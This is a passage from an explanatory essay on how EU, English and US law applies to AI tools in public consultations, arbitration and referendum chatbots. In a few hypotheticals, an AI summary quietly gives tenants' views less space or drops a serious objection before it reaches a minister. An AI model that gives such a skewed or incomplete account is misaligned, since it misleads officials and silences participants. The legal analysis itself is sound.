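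Few consultations can wait ten years, but a commissioner can give unions, tenants' associations and disability groups standing to appeal, access to the record and some money for experts. However, these groups don't speak for everyone, and people who belong to no group need the jury more. An organised group may also be the faction trying to capture the result.

### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging, and allow for human oversight. High-risk systems include those intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The category excludes systems whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

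An ordinary consultation or citizens' assembly is neither an election nor a referendum, so this rule doesn't cover most deliberation tools. It might cover a chatbot that advises people before a referendum, if its maker intends it to affect their votes. A maker who says the chatbot only informs people could argue that the rule doesn't apply, even if the chatbot changed many votes.

The Act probably covers some coordination tools more clearly. Its high-risk list includes systems that help courts interpret facts and law, and systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, at least where the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI arbitrator that issues binding decisions fits that description well, but an AI facilitator that only suggests next steps probably doesn't.

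The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list, so a buyer should check the date in the current text of the Act.

Other parts of the Act are broader. Since February 2025 it has banned manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's choices and cause significant harm, but a summary that quietly gives tenants' views less space would be hard to fit into that ban. From August 2026, makers have to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Public bodies must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A city whose staff skim the summary may therefore not have to mention the AI.

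European data protection law lets participants ask an operator for the personal data it holds about them, and the operator normally has a month to answer. The answer should include their comments and possibly the labels the tool attached to them. It won't include other people's comments, so it can't show that a whole group is missing.

Older rules on consultation may be more useful than any law about AI. In England, a public body that consults must do so while its plans can still change, give people enough information and time to reply properly, and conscientiously take the replies into account. Courts can cancel a decision that breaks these rules, but people generally must bring a case promptly and within three months. Officials may summarise the replies for a minister, but if an AI summary dropped a serious objection and the minister never heard of it, the people who raised it would have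 a reasonable case for challenging the decision.

US federal agencies must consider and respond to significant comments when they make rules. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air pollution plan on hold because the EPA had probably failed to answer an important objection. An agency that used a model to find significant comments would still be responsible for any the model missed. This duty applies to federal rulemaking, so it wouldn't help someone whose view disappeared from a voluntary state consultation such as Engaged California. That participant would need a right of appeal in state law or the program's rules.
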